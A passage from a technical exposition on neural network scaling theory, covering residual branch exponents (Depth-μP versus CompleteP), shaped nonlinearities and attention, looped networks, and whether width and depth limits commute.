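| tanh | 120 | 160 | 632 |

Roberts and Yaida suggest that this explains why very deep plain networks have higher training error than shallower ones and why residual connections fix this. The formula also gives the best w for a given shape. Below the plain network's r*, residual connections only reduce the mutual information, so by this criterion they are better left out. Far above r*, the best w is proportional to N/L. At fixed width, that means multiplying each branch by a factor proportional to 1/√L, so the branch exponent is α = 1/2.

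The argument for residual connections is plausible, but the numerical optimum is weakly supported. The criterion describes untrained networks and a single input, with no loss function or task. Roberts and Yaida justify it by its resemblance to objectives in unsupervised learning, some of which do maximize mutual information between representations. But here the dependence between neurons comes from the random variance they share, which is the same fluctuation that makes deep plain networks unreliable. Up to r*, a network therefore scores better when its signal varies more between random initializations.

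The truncation is another weakness. The book justifies it by arguing that νr* is small, but at r* the second term is two-thirds of the first for all values of k and ν, so the omitted terms could move the maximum a long way.

The optimum r* also depends heavily on the number of outputs, k, so it can't serve as a design rule for language models, which have tens of thousands of outputs. With k = 50,000 and N = 10,000, the formula gives a plain ReLU network an optimal depth of about a twentieth of a layer. With k = 10, it gives N/L = 63, which is not far from the ratio of 100 common in language models, but the resemblance is a coincidence.

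### Growing depth more slowly than width

The L/N rule for feature learning assumes the NTK scaling. Yaida's family of scalings shows what happens under other rules, with a parameter q that runs from 0 (the NTK scaling) to 1 (μP). Yaida requires signals to keep a size of order 1 in every hidden layer and every layer to contribute equally to the NTK. The output must also change by order 1 in a step. Together, these conditions leave only the size of the initial output free. At a given q, the initial variance of the output weights is proportional to 1/N^(1+q), and the hidden layers' learning rates are N^q times larger than under the NTK scaling.

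Feature learning in this family stays constant when L grows in proportion to N^(1−q), but the random fluctuations of the hidden signals depend on L/N for every q.

Suppose a network has 10 layers of width 100, and we increase the width to 10,000. At q = 0, constant feature learning requires 1,000 layers, and L/N stays at 0.1. At q = 1/2, it requires 100 layers, and L/N falls to 0.01. At q = 1, the network can stay at 10 layers, and L/N falls to 0.001.

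Intermediate values of q give a limit that, according to Yaida, earlier work had missed. Fluctuations from one random draw to the next disappear, as they do under μP, but the strength of feature learning remains adjustable through the ratio L/N^(1−q). When this ratio is small, one can calculate training by adding successive corrections to the frozen-kernel solution. Under μP at fixed depth, feature learning has full strength from the start, and no such expansion works.

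Yang pointed out to Yaida that the family already appears in Yang and Hu's paper as "uniform parametrization". Yaida adds the idea that depth could restore feature learning.

The calculation does not determine which q gives the best trained network, and Yaida left that choice open in 2022 because both theory and systematic experiments were lacking. For tasks that benefit from learned features, he advises keeping L/N^(1−q) constant. His derivation assumes plain fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities and ordinary gradient descent. At q = 1 the rule gives no reason to add layers, so it can't explain why large models under μP should be deep.

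### Flattening the nonlinearity

Great depth causes another problem in plain networks, because a ReLU layer makes the vectors for different inputs more alike. Let ρ be the correlation between the vectors of two inputs, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. An infinitely wide ReLU layer changes ρ to

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ · arccos(−ρ)) / π.

Two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation approaches 1, so a very deep untrained network gives almost the same output for every input. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) connects this collapse to exploding gradients and finds that the collapse happens faster at finite width than the formula predicts. Random fluctuations push the correlation toward 1, where the fluctuations become small, so the correlation tends to stay there.

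An ordinary ReLU therefore has no useful limit at fixed L/N. Each layer changes ρ by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so over a number of layers proportional to N, ρ goes to 1. To get a useful limit, the systematic change per layer must be of order 1/N. Li and colleagues achieve this by *shaping* the nonlinearity, making it closer to a straight line as width grows. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The shaped version has slopes 1 + c₊/√N and 1 + c₋/√N, for constants c₊ and c₋. With c₊ = 0 and c₋ = −1, the slope for negative inputs is 0.9 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 10,000. The change in ρ is proportional to the square of the difference between the slopes, so it is of order 1/N, as required.

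Let V_ℓ be the table of inner products between the vectors of all inputs at layer ℓ, divided by N. With shaping, it follows

V_{ℓ+1} ≈ V_ℓ + b(V_ℓ)/N + (random term of size 1/√N),

where b describes the effect of the nonlinearity. Over N layers the b terms add up to a change of order 1. So do the random terms, since N of them with random signs sum to about √N × 1/√N. In the limit, V follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a path with a steady drift and continual random shocks. Layer ℓ corresponds to time ℓ/N, so the aspect ratio L/N is simply the length of time for which the process runs. Li and colleagues prove that the 1/√N rate is the only one that works. If the nonlinearity flattens faster, the limiting network is linear, and if it flattens more slowly, the correlations collapse.

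Li and colleagues compared the SDE with 8,192 random networks that had 150 layers of width 150, using inputs with correlation 0.3. The SDE's distribution of final correlations closely matched that of the networks. The infinite-width calculation gives a single number, which was a poor estimate because the true distribution is strongly skewed. In earlier experiments that they cite, shaped nonlinearities let deep image classifiers train much faster without normalization layers, but those experiments used shapes found by numerical search rather than the 1/√N rule.

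### Shaping attention

Attention can make vectors alike even faster than a ReLU does. In an untrained transformer the attention weights are often nearly equal, so every token receives nearly the same average over the sequence, and after many layers the vectors of all tokens point in almost the same direction. Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, apply the idea of shaping to this problem. For a sequence of m tokens, they replace the m × m matrix A of attention weights by

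A = I + softmax(Y/τ) − (1/m)·**1**, with τ = τ₀ √(N·n_k).

Y holds the dot products between queries and keys, and softmax turns each row of Y/τ into positive weights that sum to 1. I is the identity matrix, **1** is a matrix of ones, n_k is the number of coordinates in a query or key, and τ₀ is a constant. Subtracting 1/m removes the equal-weight average, which would otherwise change the vectors by a fixed amount in every layer. Adding I makes each token attend mainly to itself. Making the divisor τ larger than the usual √n_k keeps the remaining differences in attention small enough for a limit to exist. If n_k grows in proportion to N, τ grows like n_k, as it also does in μP for a different reason. In simulations with 150 layers of width 300, leaving out any of these changes made the correlations collapse or the signal blow up.

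Noci and colleagues keep residual connections but give the branch a share w of the variance that does not depend on depth. For a feedforward block with two matrices and a shaped ReLU, the drift and the variance of the random shocks are both proportional to w. A network with w = 1/4 and L/N = 1 therefore behaves at initialization like one with w = 1/2 and L/N = 1/2. Weaker branches make a network effectively shallower, which supports the direction of Roberts and Yaida's result without relying on their information criterion.

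In the theory of the shaped transformer, the drift caused by attention grows with the cube of V, so the SDE may have no solution beyond some finite time. Noci and colleagues produced blow-ups consistently only with large branch weights and starting vectors about ten times their normal size. In brief training tests that they call preliminary, a shaped transformer without normalization layers learned about as fast as well-tuned standard ones. Their theorems, like those of Li and colleagues, cover only untrained networks. In June 2026, Li gave a talk on joint work with Hanin and Noci about feature learning at fixed L/N, *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*.

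The dependence on L/N persists in these residual networks because the branches have the same strength whatever the network's depth. If each branch is multiplied by 1/√L, the effect of the random shocks vanishes in the limit, and the signal's statistics at initialization no longer depend on L/N. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) proves that residual networks can also have a limit during training without a fixed ratio of depth to width.

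## How much each layer may add in a residual network

Multiplying each branch by 1/√L removes the dependence on L/N at initialization, but so does a smaller factor such as 1/L. In the rule h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), the branch exponent α sets how much each layer adds. If the layers add too much, the vector explodes as the network gets deeper. If they add too little, they either learn almost nothing or need weight changes so large that the blocks themselves explode. α must therefore lie in the range from 1/2 to 1, and networks at the two ends of that range learn differently.

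### Random branches need α of at least 1/2

The simplest block multiplies the vector by one N × N matrix, F_ℓ(h) = W_ℓ h, whose entries are independent draws with variance 1/N. Let S_ℓ again be the average squared coordinate after layer ℓ. The block's output has the same average squared coordinate as its input, and it is as likely to point along the input as against it. The cross term therefore averages to zero, and on average

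S_ℓ = S_{ℓ−1} · (1 + L^(−2α)), which gives S_L = S_0 · (1 + L^(−2α))^L.

| S_L / S_0 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 10^30 | 10^3010 |
| α = 1/4 | 14,000 | 10^43 |
| α = 1/2 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| α = 1 | 1.01 | 1.0001 |

As L grows, the ratio tends to infinity for α below 1/2, to e for α = 1/2, and to 1 for α above 1/2. Dey and colleagues do this calculation for ReLU, which passes on half the variance, so their limit at α = 1/2 is √e ≈ 1.65.

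Most transformers normalize the vector before each branch, so a branch adds the same variance however large the vector has become. At α = 0, S then grows in proportion to L instead of exponentially, and 1/2 is still the smallest exponent that keeps S bounded.

The calculation assumes that the branches average to zero. If a block ends with a ReLU instead of a matrix, its output is never negative. Each branch then adds a positive amount of order 1/√L to a typical coordinate, and L such amounts add up to at least order √L. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics* that such networks can diverge at α = 1/2. Putting the nonlinearity before the matrix or subtracting the branch's mean avoids the problem.

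### Learned changes add up, so the learning rate depends on depth

The branches are independent at initialization, so they partly cancel, but the changes that training makes to them are correlated. Backpropagation follows a rule much like the forward one, in which the gradient at layer ℓ − 1 equals the gradient at layer ℓ plus a term of size L^(−α). Neighboring layers therefore receive nearly the same gradient, and even distant layers receive correlated ones. Their updates push the vector in similar directions, so the effects of L updates add up to about L times the effect of one.

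Under Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η. The N changes in a row of the matrix line up with the incoming activations, as they do in μP, so the block's output changes by about ηN. The branch factor reduces this to ηN · L^(−α), and the L layers together change the final vector by

L · L^(−α) · ηN = ηN · L^(1−α).

For this to stay of order 1, the learning rate must be

η = η₀ · L^(α−1) / N,

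where η₀ is the constant that one tunes. When the depth quadruples, the rate falls to a quarter at α = 0, falls to half at α = 1/2, and stays the same at α = 1. (One formula in the main text of *Don't be lazy* has the exponent of L reversed, but the derivation in its appendix and its table of settings agree with the rule above.)

Plain SGD needs a different power of L because it doesn't divide out the size of the gradient. The branch factor multiplies each gradient by L^(−α), so the learning rate must scale as L^(2α−1), which is constant at α = 1/2 and proportional to L at α = 1.

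### Why α should not exceed 1

Under this Adam rule, the output of each block, before the branch factor, changes by about ηN = η₀ · L^(α−1). This change doesn't grow with depth for α up to 1. At α = 3/2, it is of order 10 when L = 100 and 100 when L = 10,000, so the activations inside the blocks explode even though the final vector changes by a moderate amount. If the learning rate were lowered until each block's output changed by order 1, the final vector would change by only L^(1−α), which is 0.1 at L = 100, and the effect of training would vanish as the depth grew.

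*Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) classifies all combinations of two exponents, α and γ, for networks with one matrix per block. Each branch has the factor L^(−α), and each weight update has a size proportional to L^(−γ). μP sets the dependence on width.

| Exponents | Behavior as L grows |
|---|---|
| α < 1/2 | The vector explodes before training |
| α ≥ 1/2, α + γ < 1 | The vector or the output explodes during training |
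| α ≥ 1/2, α + γ > 1 | Training has no effect in the limit |
| α + γ = 1, α > 1 | Activations inside the blocks explode during training |
| α + γ = 1, 1/2 ≤ α ≤ 1 | Training is stable and changes the features |

The last row is the Adam rule derived above, with γ = 1 − α. It allows an interval of exponents, so choosing one requires another criterion.

### The case for α = 1/2

Yang and colleagues choose α = γ = 1/2 and call the result Depth-μP. They explain it with a network of width 1, in which each matrix is a single number w_ℓ. After one step of SGD, the final value is

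h_L = h_0 · (1 + w_1/√L − τ_1/L) · … · (1 + w_L/√L − τ_L/L),

where the w_ℓ are the random initial weights and τ_ℓ/L is the effect of the update, with τ_ℓ nearly the same in every layer. In a network with 10,000 layers, a typical initial weight contributes plus or minus 0.01 and an update contributes about 0.0001. The initial contributions mostly cancel and sum to about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The updates all have the same sign and also sum to about 1. As with width in μP, changing each weight by about 1% is enough to change the output by as much as its own size.

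One objection to this argument is that training might make the layers alike. If every layer had the same weight w, the product would become (1 + w/√L)^L, which for w = 1 is about 14,000 at L = 100 and grows without bound as L increases. A branch factor of 1/L would keep the product bounded even then. Yang and colleagues reply that the layers never become alike, because their random initial weights stay much larger than the shared part that training adds. Their limit takes the width to infinity first and then the depth, with a fixed number of training steps. If the number of steps grew with depth, training could enlarge the shared part and weaken this reply.

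By the argument so far, α = 1/2 and α = 1 are both safe. Yang and colleagues prefer 1/2 because of *feature diversity*, which is how much the features differ between layers. The L random branches together contribute about √L · L^(−α) to the final vector. This is of order 1 at every depth when α = 1/2, but when α = 1 it is only 0.1 for 100 layers and 0.01 for 10,000. In a very deep network with α above 1/2, the random part is therefore negligible, leaving only the learned part, which changes gradually from one layer to the next.

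Over 100 consecutive layers of a 10,000-layer network, the random branches move the vector by √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 at α = 1/2. At α = 1, they move it by √100 × 0.0001 = 0.001, and the learned changes, which add up without cancelling, move it by 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The vector therefore moves about a tenth as far across those layers at α = 1 as at α = 1/2. In the infinite-depth limit, it follows a smooth curve (an ODE) for α above 1/2 and a jagged path (an SDE) at α = 1/2. Yang and colleagues call the smooth limits *redundant* because nearby layers give nearly the same output. By their criterion, Depth-μP is the only choice that maximizes both feature learning and feature diversity.

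Bordelon, Noci and colleagues studied the same 1/√L scaling in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023). They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics, to derive equations for training at infinite depth.

Yang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that diversity in this sense makes a network better. Among nonlinearities that are homogeneous (doubling the input doubles the output), they find that the absolute value gives the most diversity, and networks that used it performed significantly better in their experiments. This supports using diversity to choose a nonlinearity, but it is only indirect evidence about α, because random differences between layers are not necessarily useful.

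### The case for α = 1: what happens inside a block

Depth-μP rests on an analysis of blocks with one matrix, but the feedforward block of a transformer has two and the attention branch has four. Dey and colleagues show what changes with a second matrix, again using a network of width 1. The block multiplies h by a and then by b, so

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + L^(−α) · b · a · h_{ℓ−1}.

The learning-rate rule above makes both weights move by about L^(α−1). Write Δa and Δb for these changes. For a given input h, they change the block's contribution by

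L^(−α) · (b·Δa + a·Δb) · h + L^(−α) · Δa·Δb · h.

The first term is linear in the weight changes and has size L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = 1/L for every α. The second is quadratic and has size L^(−α) · L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The quadratic term is therefore L^(α−1) times the size of the linear one.

| Size, leaving out constants | L = 4 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term, any α | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic term, α = 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
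| Quadratic term, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Ratio, α = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ratio, α = 3/4 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Ratio, α = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio's actual value depends on the initial weights and the tuned learning rate, so it need not be 1 at α = 1, but there it doesn't change with depth. At α = 1/2, it falls by a factor of five between 4 and 100 layers and goes to zero as depth grows. In that limit, each block responds linearly to changes in its own weights, so it trains lazily.

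In a feedforward block, the first matrix determines which patterns the hidden neurons respond to, and the second determines what those neurons add to the vector. The quadratic term is the effect of changing both matrices at once, such as pairing a new pattern with a new response. At α = 1/2, a very deep network loses this effect within each block. Terms that need more simultaneous changes shrink even more. A term with k changed matrices has size L^(−α) · L^(k(α−1)), so at α = 1/2 and L = 100, the term in which all four attention matrices change is 1,000 times smaller than the linear one.

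The network as a whole is not lazy at α = 1/2. Its final vector still changes by order 1, and later layers respond nonlinearly to what earlier layers have learned. Dey and colleagues therefore state a stricter condition, *complete feature learning*. They call a layer lazy with respect to a set of weights if it depends nonlinearly on those weights at finite size, but the relative difference between its true change and its linearized change goes to zero as N and L grow. Complete feature learning requires that neither the output nor any layer be lazy with respect to any set of weights. Within the allowed range, only α = 1 satisfies this condition, which is why that choice is called *CompleteP*.

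Dey and colleagues offer one possible intuition for why this condition might help hyperparameters transfer across depths. The best learning rate for a shallow network depends on both the linear and the quadratic term. At α = 1/2, the balance between these terms shifts as layers are added, so tuning a deep network is a different problem from tuning a shallow one. The balance stays fixed at α = 1, which is a reason to expect better transfer.

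Yang and colleagues had already found that Depth-μP fails for blocks with two or more layers. For such a network to keep its diversity, they write, the matrices within a block must interact additively instead of multiplicatively at great depth, which is the same loss of the quadratic term. They concluded that no exponent gives a fully satisfactory limit for these blocks, since the exponents that avoid this problem make the layers redundant. The two papers largely agree about what α = 1/2 does to a two-matrix block, but they disagree about whether it is acceptable to lose diversity between layers in order to keep the blocks nonlinear.

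The effect of setting α = 1 also depends on the block. In a very deep network of linear one-matrix blocks, the initial weights have almost no influence on the forward pass or on what each block learns. When a block has two matrices, the gradient for each one passes through the other, so the random initial weights still determine which features the block starts from and how they change, even though their direct contribution to the vector passed between blocks vanishes.

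### The remaining settings

The learning rates for biases and for the trainable gains in normalization layers must scale with depth as those for the matrices do. A bias that changes by δ adds L^(−α)·δ to the vector, and these additions align across layers, so its Adam learning rate must scale as L^(α−1). This rate has no factor of 1/N, because a bias is not summed over N inputs. Deepening a network from 2 to 128 layers at α = 1/2 without changing the bias rates multiplies the combined effect of the bias updates by √64 = 8. Dey and colleagues initially found α = 1/2 unstable in transformers for this reason, and it became stable once they corrected the rates for biases and normalization layers.

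Adam also adds a small constant ε to its estimate of the gradient's size, then divides by the sum. Gradients inside a block have size L^(−α)/N. If ε stays fixed while N and L grow, it eventually exceeds the gradients and the updates shrink, so ε should scale as L^(−α)/N too. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, needs no correction for depth. In AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, that fraction is the learning rate times a coefficient λ, and λ must grow in proportion to N to cancel the 1/N in the learning rate.

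| Setting inside the blocks | Depth-μP, α = 1/2 | CompleteP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch factor | 1/√L | 1/L |
| Adam rate for matrices | η₀/(N√L) | η₀/N |
| Adam rate for biases and gains | η₀/√L | η₀ |
| Adam ε | ε₀/(N√L) | ε₀/(NL) |
| AdamW coefficient λ | λ₀N | λ₀N |

In practice, one replaces N and L with their ratios to the width and depth of the small network used for tuning. The network has one input layer and one output layer at any depth, so their learning rates don't depend on L.

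### One matrix or several

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* that both exponents come from applying the same requirements to different blocks. Let c be the branch factor, w the size of each initial matrix and δ the size of its update. Size means the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, adjusted for the matrix's input and output dimensions. Under the usual μP initialization, w is of order 1.

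With one matrix per block, initial stability requires c·w to be at most of order 1/√L. The updates align across layers, so each can contribute at most order 1/L, and making full use of them means setting

c·δ = 1/L.

These conditions allow both c = 1/√L with δ = 1/√L and c = 1/L with δ = 1. Choosing c = 1/√L preserves the effect of the initial weights on changes coming from earlier layers, while c = 1/L lets each matrix change by as much as its initial size. Zheng and colleagues leave open which is better for a given training objective.

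With two matrices, an update can act through one changed matrix or through both. If each of these effects is to be as large as stability permits, then

c·w·δ = 1/L and c·δ² = 1/L.

Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = w, so c·w² = 1/L. With w = 1, the branch factor must be 1/L, so α = 1.

A block with any larger fixed number of matrices behaves like a block with two. Changing any one matrix replaces a factor w with a factor δ of equal size, so every combination of changes still contributes order 1/L.

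The condition fixes the product c·w², not c alone. At L = 100, a branch factor of c = 0.01 with matrices of the usual size satisfies it. So does c = 1/√L = 0.1 if both matrices start at about 0.32 of their usual size, since 0.1 × 0.32² ≈ 0.01. Branch exponents from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers initialize their weights in the same way.

Zheng and colleagues derive these rules for one training step of a linear network. With further assumptions, they extend the rules to nonlinear networks, several training examples and a fixed number of steps. The derivation explains why theories of one-matrix and two-matrix blocks gave different answers. It doesn't prove that networks with α = 1 perform better, because the derivation requires the quadratic term to be as large as possible. If the only requirement were that this term not explode, α = 1/2 would also be allowed.

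Yao and colleagues propose another remedy, which keeps α = 1/2. In two-matrix blocks trained with SGD, they find that the first matrix's hidden features change by only about 1/√L, while the second matrix still changes the residual vector at full strength. They therefore multiply the first matrix's learning rate by √L, which restores changes of order 1 in the hidden features. In tests on image classifiers, this correction brought the best learning rates for different depths closer together and improved a network with 64 blocks.

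The counting used in this section suggests that the remedy shouldn't stay stable at a fixed learning rate as L goes to infinity. The second matrix turns changes in the hidden features into changes in the residual vector, and these align across layers. If the hidden features change by order 1, the L branches together change the vector by about L · (1/√L) = √L, which is a factor of 8 for 64 blocks and 32 for 1,000. A small enough learning rate can hide this growth at moderate depth.

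### Deriving α = 1 without the laziness condition

Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, argue for α = 1 without appealing to lazy learning. They treat each block as a single map and require both the map and its change in training to have a norm of order 1. The norm is roughly the factor by which a map stretches a vector. If the branch factor is c, each layer can multiply the norm of the network so far by about 1 + c. After L layers the norm is at most about (1 + c)^L, which stays bounded only if c is at most of order 1/L. The branches would vanish if c shrank faster than 1/L, so c = 1/L.

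Adding norms this way treats all the branches as if they pointed in the same direction. For 100 layers and c = 0.1, it allows growth by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 14,000. The variance calculation shows that random branches of the same strength enlarge the vector by a factor of only √2.70 ≈ 1.6, because they mostly cancel. The bound is valid but very loose at initialization, and it doesn't rule out α = 1/2.

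A stronger argument requires only that every block change by order 1 during training. These changes align, so their combined effect is about L·c, which stays of order 1 only if c = 1/L. The argument doesn't depend on linearization and applies even to one-matrix blocks. But it assumes a requirement that Depth-μP drops. At α = 1/2, each block changes by only about 1/√L of its size, and the network relies on many small changes adding up.

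For two-matrix blocks with weights of order 1, the conditions of Dey, Zheng and Chickering and colleagues all require training to change each block by an amount comparable to the block itself. This requirement implies α = 1. Stability and a nonvanishing change in the final vector don't imply the requirement, so the choice of α within the range depends on which kind of learning helps a network more.

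### When the layers share their weights

A *looped* network applies the same layers R times, which adds steps of computation without adding parameters. When a single block is repeated, the random contributions no longer cancel, because every loop uses the same random matrix W. In a linear network with branch factor c, the part of the signal that passes through W once is R·c·W·h_0, whereas R independent matrices would give a sum of size only √R·c. At R = 100 and c = 1/√R = 0.1, this part has size 10 in the looped network and 1 in the ordinary one. The branch factor must therefore be no larger than about 1/R even before training.

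Training then narrows the remaining choices for how c scales with R. One weight update acts in all R loops, so its total effect is about R·c·δ, where δ is the change it makes to the block's output in a single pass. Stability in the first loop limits δ to order 1, so c must be at least of order 1/R for the total effect to be of order 1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Loop-μP* that c must equal a constant times 1/R, with a learning rate that doesn't depend on R. They prove this for linear networks trained with SGD and extend it to nonlinear networks and Adam under additional assumptions.

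If a stack of L different layers runs R times, the loop factor 1/R multiplies the ordinary depth factor 1/L^α. The exponent on R must be 1, whereas α can range from 1/2 to 1. Wang and colleagues use α = 1/2, which gives 1/(R√L), though they note that the loop factor also combines with α = 1. With α = 1/2, a stack of 12 layers looped 8 times needs a branch factor of about 0.036, while an ordinary network of 96 different layers needs about 0.10.

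## Letting width and depth grow together

Theories of very deep networks usually let the width N go to infinity first and then add layers, because infinite width removes the randomness of the initial weights and makes the calculation easier. The result describes a network with 100 layers and width 1,000 only if the two limits *commute*, meaning that every route to infinite width and depth leads to the same answer. In plain networks, the limits do not commute.

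### Commuting limits before training

Residual networks with weak enough branches have commuting limits at initialization. A linear network with one matrix per block and α = 1/2 shows why. Let S_ℓ again be the average squared coordinate after layer ℓ. Each layer multiplies it by

1 + 1/L + (a random term with mean zero and variance about 4/(LN)).

The random term comes from the overlap between the incoming vector and the branch. This overlap is a sum of N products with random signs. In a plain linear network, the corresponding variance per layer is 2/N. Over L layers, the variance of log S_L is therefore about 4/N in the residual network and 2L/N in the plain one. When N and L both increase from 100 to 10,000, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.0004 in the residual network but stays at 2 in the plain one.

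In *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, Hayou and Yang (2023) studied ReLU networks with α = 1/2. They multiplied the vectors of two inputs at a given layer coordinate by coordinate and averaged the products. They proved that this average converges to a fixed number as N and L grow, whatever the ratio of N to L, and that its root-mean-square error is at most a constant times (1/√N + 1/√L).

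Their proof takes the depth to infinity first. At finite width this gives an SDE, which L steps approximate with an error of order 1/√L. *Commutative Scaling of Width and Depth in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2024) takes the width to infinity first. This removes the randomness before the depth grows and leaves an ordinary differential equation, which L steps approximate with an error of order 1/L. The bound improves to 1/√N + 1/L, and simulations match the new depth rate.

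Hayou also lets the branch factor vary from layer to layer. The vector stays bounded if and only if the sum of the squared factors is bounded. With α = 1 that sum goes to zero, so the limits commute trivially, because the infinite network passes its input on unchanged before training. A constant factor below 1 on the skip path, as in the shaped transformer of Noci and colleagues, removes this property because the contributions of early layers shrink exponentially with depth.

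### Training couples the layers

None of this covers training. An earlier version of Hayou's paper, *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), conjectured that the limits also commute during training under suitable scaling. This is hard to prove because the existing proofs rely on the layers' weight matrices being independent. The gradient for one matrix contains the forward signal, which depends on all earlier layers, and the backward signal, which depends on all later ones, so after a single training step every matrix depends on every other.

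Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, settle the linear case for α = 1/2. Their network has one matrix per block, μP scaling in width, and fixed input and output weights. For any fixed number of gradient steps, the root-mean-square distance between the network's output and its limit is at most

C · (1/√N + 1/√L),

where C doesn't depend on N or L. They write out the proof for a single training example and extend it to finite training sets.

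The theorem requires *gradient clipping*, a common safeguard that shrinks any update whose total size exceeds a set threshold. Without it, the output still approaches the same limit for nearly all random initializations, but after one step its mean square goes to infinity with depth at every fixed width. Clipping limits the effect of the rare initializations that cause this. For example, every layer might happen to enlarge one coordinate by a factor of about 1 + 1/(4N), which has probability roughly e^(−L²/(8N)). The output error and the signals in the gradient are then exponentially large in L, so every layer receives an enormous update, and the next forward pass multiplies L of these together. The squared output is roughly e^(L²/N), which grows faster than the probability shrinks.

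Zhang and Hayou trained networks along five paths, from L = 2N to N = 20L, on artificial regression data and HIGGS, a physics classification dataset. The outputs differed between paths at small sizes but converged as both dimensions grew. The error fell as 1/√N with width but close to 1/L with depth, so it probably falls faster with depth than the proved rate. Networks using each of five common nonlinearities behaved the same way as the smaller of the two dimensions grew to 256, though the evidence for these networks is only experimental.

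### Thin layers that add up to a wide one

For α = 1, the theory covers nonlinear blocks and treats the hidden width M as a separate quantity. Chizat writes each layer as an average over M units:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (1/(ML)) · Σ_j G(h_{ℓ−1}, z_{jℓ}), summed over j = 1, …, M.

A unit is one hidden neuron or one attention head, z_{jℓ} stands for all its weights, and G is the vector it adds. For now, N is fixed.

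With L = 1,000 layers and M = 1 neuron per layer, each layer changes the vector by about a thousandth of its size. Over 50 consecutive layers the vector changes by at most about 5%, so those 50 neurons receive nearly the same input. Their outputs add up almost as they would if all 50 neurons were in one layer.

Now replace the average over units by its expected value. With s = ℓ/L as a position between 0 and 1, the vector follows

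dh/ds = mean of G(h, z) over the distribution of weights at position s.

This equation describes a network that is infinitely deep and has infinitely many neurons at every depth. A real network solves it numerically in L steps, as in Euler's method, which introduces an error of order 1/L. At each step it also estimates the mean from M random units. The whole network samples ML units, so the sampling error is of order 1/√(ML).

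Chizat therefore calls ML the *effective width*. Doubling the number of layers increases it as much as doubling their width, so a network with one neuron per layer approaches the infinitely wide network as L grows. An earlier bound by Ding and colleagues, 1/L + 1/√M, goes to zero only if M grows as well.

The argument must also hold during training, when the units are no longer independent draws. Each unit's update depends on the other units only through the forward and backward vectors. If those vectors are close to their deterministic limits, each unit moves almost as it would in the infinite network, so the units stay nearly independent. This keeps the vectors close to their limits at the next step. Chizat applies this reasoning step by step, a technique probabilists call propagation of chaos.

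In a small test with N = 10 and ten training examples, the distance between outputs after 100 steps closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(ML), at a point where the loss was already near zero. The formula gives these values:

| Shape | Step error | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1, L = 100 | 0.0015 | 0.022 |
| M = 100, L = 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 |
| M = 1, L = 10,000 | 0.000015 | 0.0022 |

Multiplying either M or L by 100 cuts the sampling error tenfold. Chizat compares this to training with random batches, where L corresponds to the number of small steps and M to the batch size. For a fixed product ML, a larger M lets more of the computation run in parallel but doesn't bring the network closer to its limit.

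### Three sources of error

When the blocks have two matrices, the sampling error also depends on the residual width N. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to the average, over N coordinates, of the products of its outgoing weights and the backward vector. At initialization these products have random signs, so their average is of order 1/√N. For neurons to learn at full strength, their outgoing weights must be √N times larger. This also multiplies the sampling error by √N, from 1/√(ML) to √(N/(ML)) = √ρ.

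In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass add the last step, in which N goes to infinity too. After a fixed number of training steps, the distance from the limit is at most a constant times

1/L + √(N/(ML)) + 1/√N.

The final term arises because the network repeatedly averages over N coordinates, for instance when a neuron takes the residual vector as input, and these averages fluctuate by 1/√N. The proof compares the real network with an infinitely deep one of the same residual width, compares that network with one where N is also infinite, and adds the two errors. In the limit, the output is deterministic, and the coordinates of the residual vector behave like independent draws of one random process.

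For the two transformer shapes that Kaplan and colleagues trained, with M = 4N in the feedforward blocks, the terms are as follows.

| Term | What is finite | L = 48, N = 1,600 | L = 207, N = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/L | Number of steps | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| √(N/(ML)) | Number of sampled neurons | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| 1/√N | Number of coordinates | 0.025 | 0.036 |

Each term has its own constant, which the theorem doesn't give, so only numbers within a row are comparable. In tests with L = 50, fitting the error in the final residual vector after 15 steps gave constants of 0.8 for the second term and 2.5 for the third.

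The error in the output was smaller, and its second term appeared to be ρ instead of √ρ, which the paper offers as a conjecture. The paper's explanation is that the output weights average over the coordinates, so independent sampling errors mostly cancel and only the effects of pairs of errors remain.

The proof assumes that ρ goes to zero and that M grows at least in proportion to N and at least as fast as log L. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass believe that only the first assumption is necessary. Until someone removes the others, the one-neuron-per-layer result holds only for fixed N. The theorem also uses a form of clipping. Its constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so it shows how the error depends on the network's shape but gives no useful numerical guarantee for a long training run.

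### Keeping the ratio above zero

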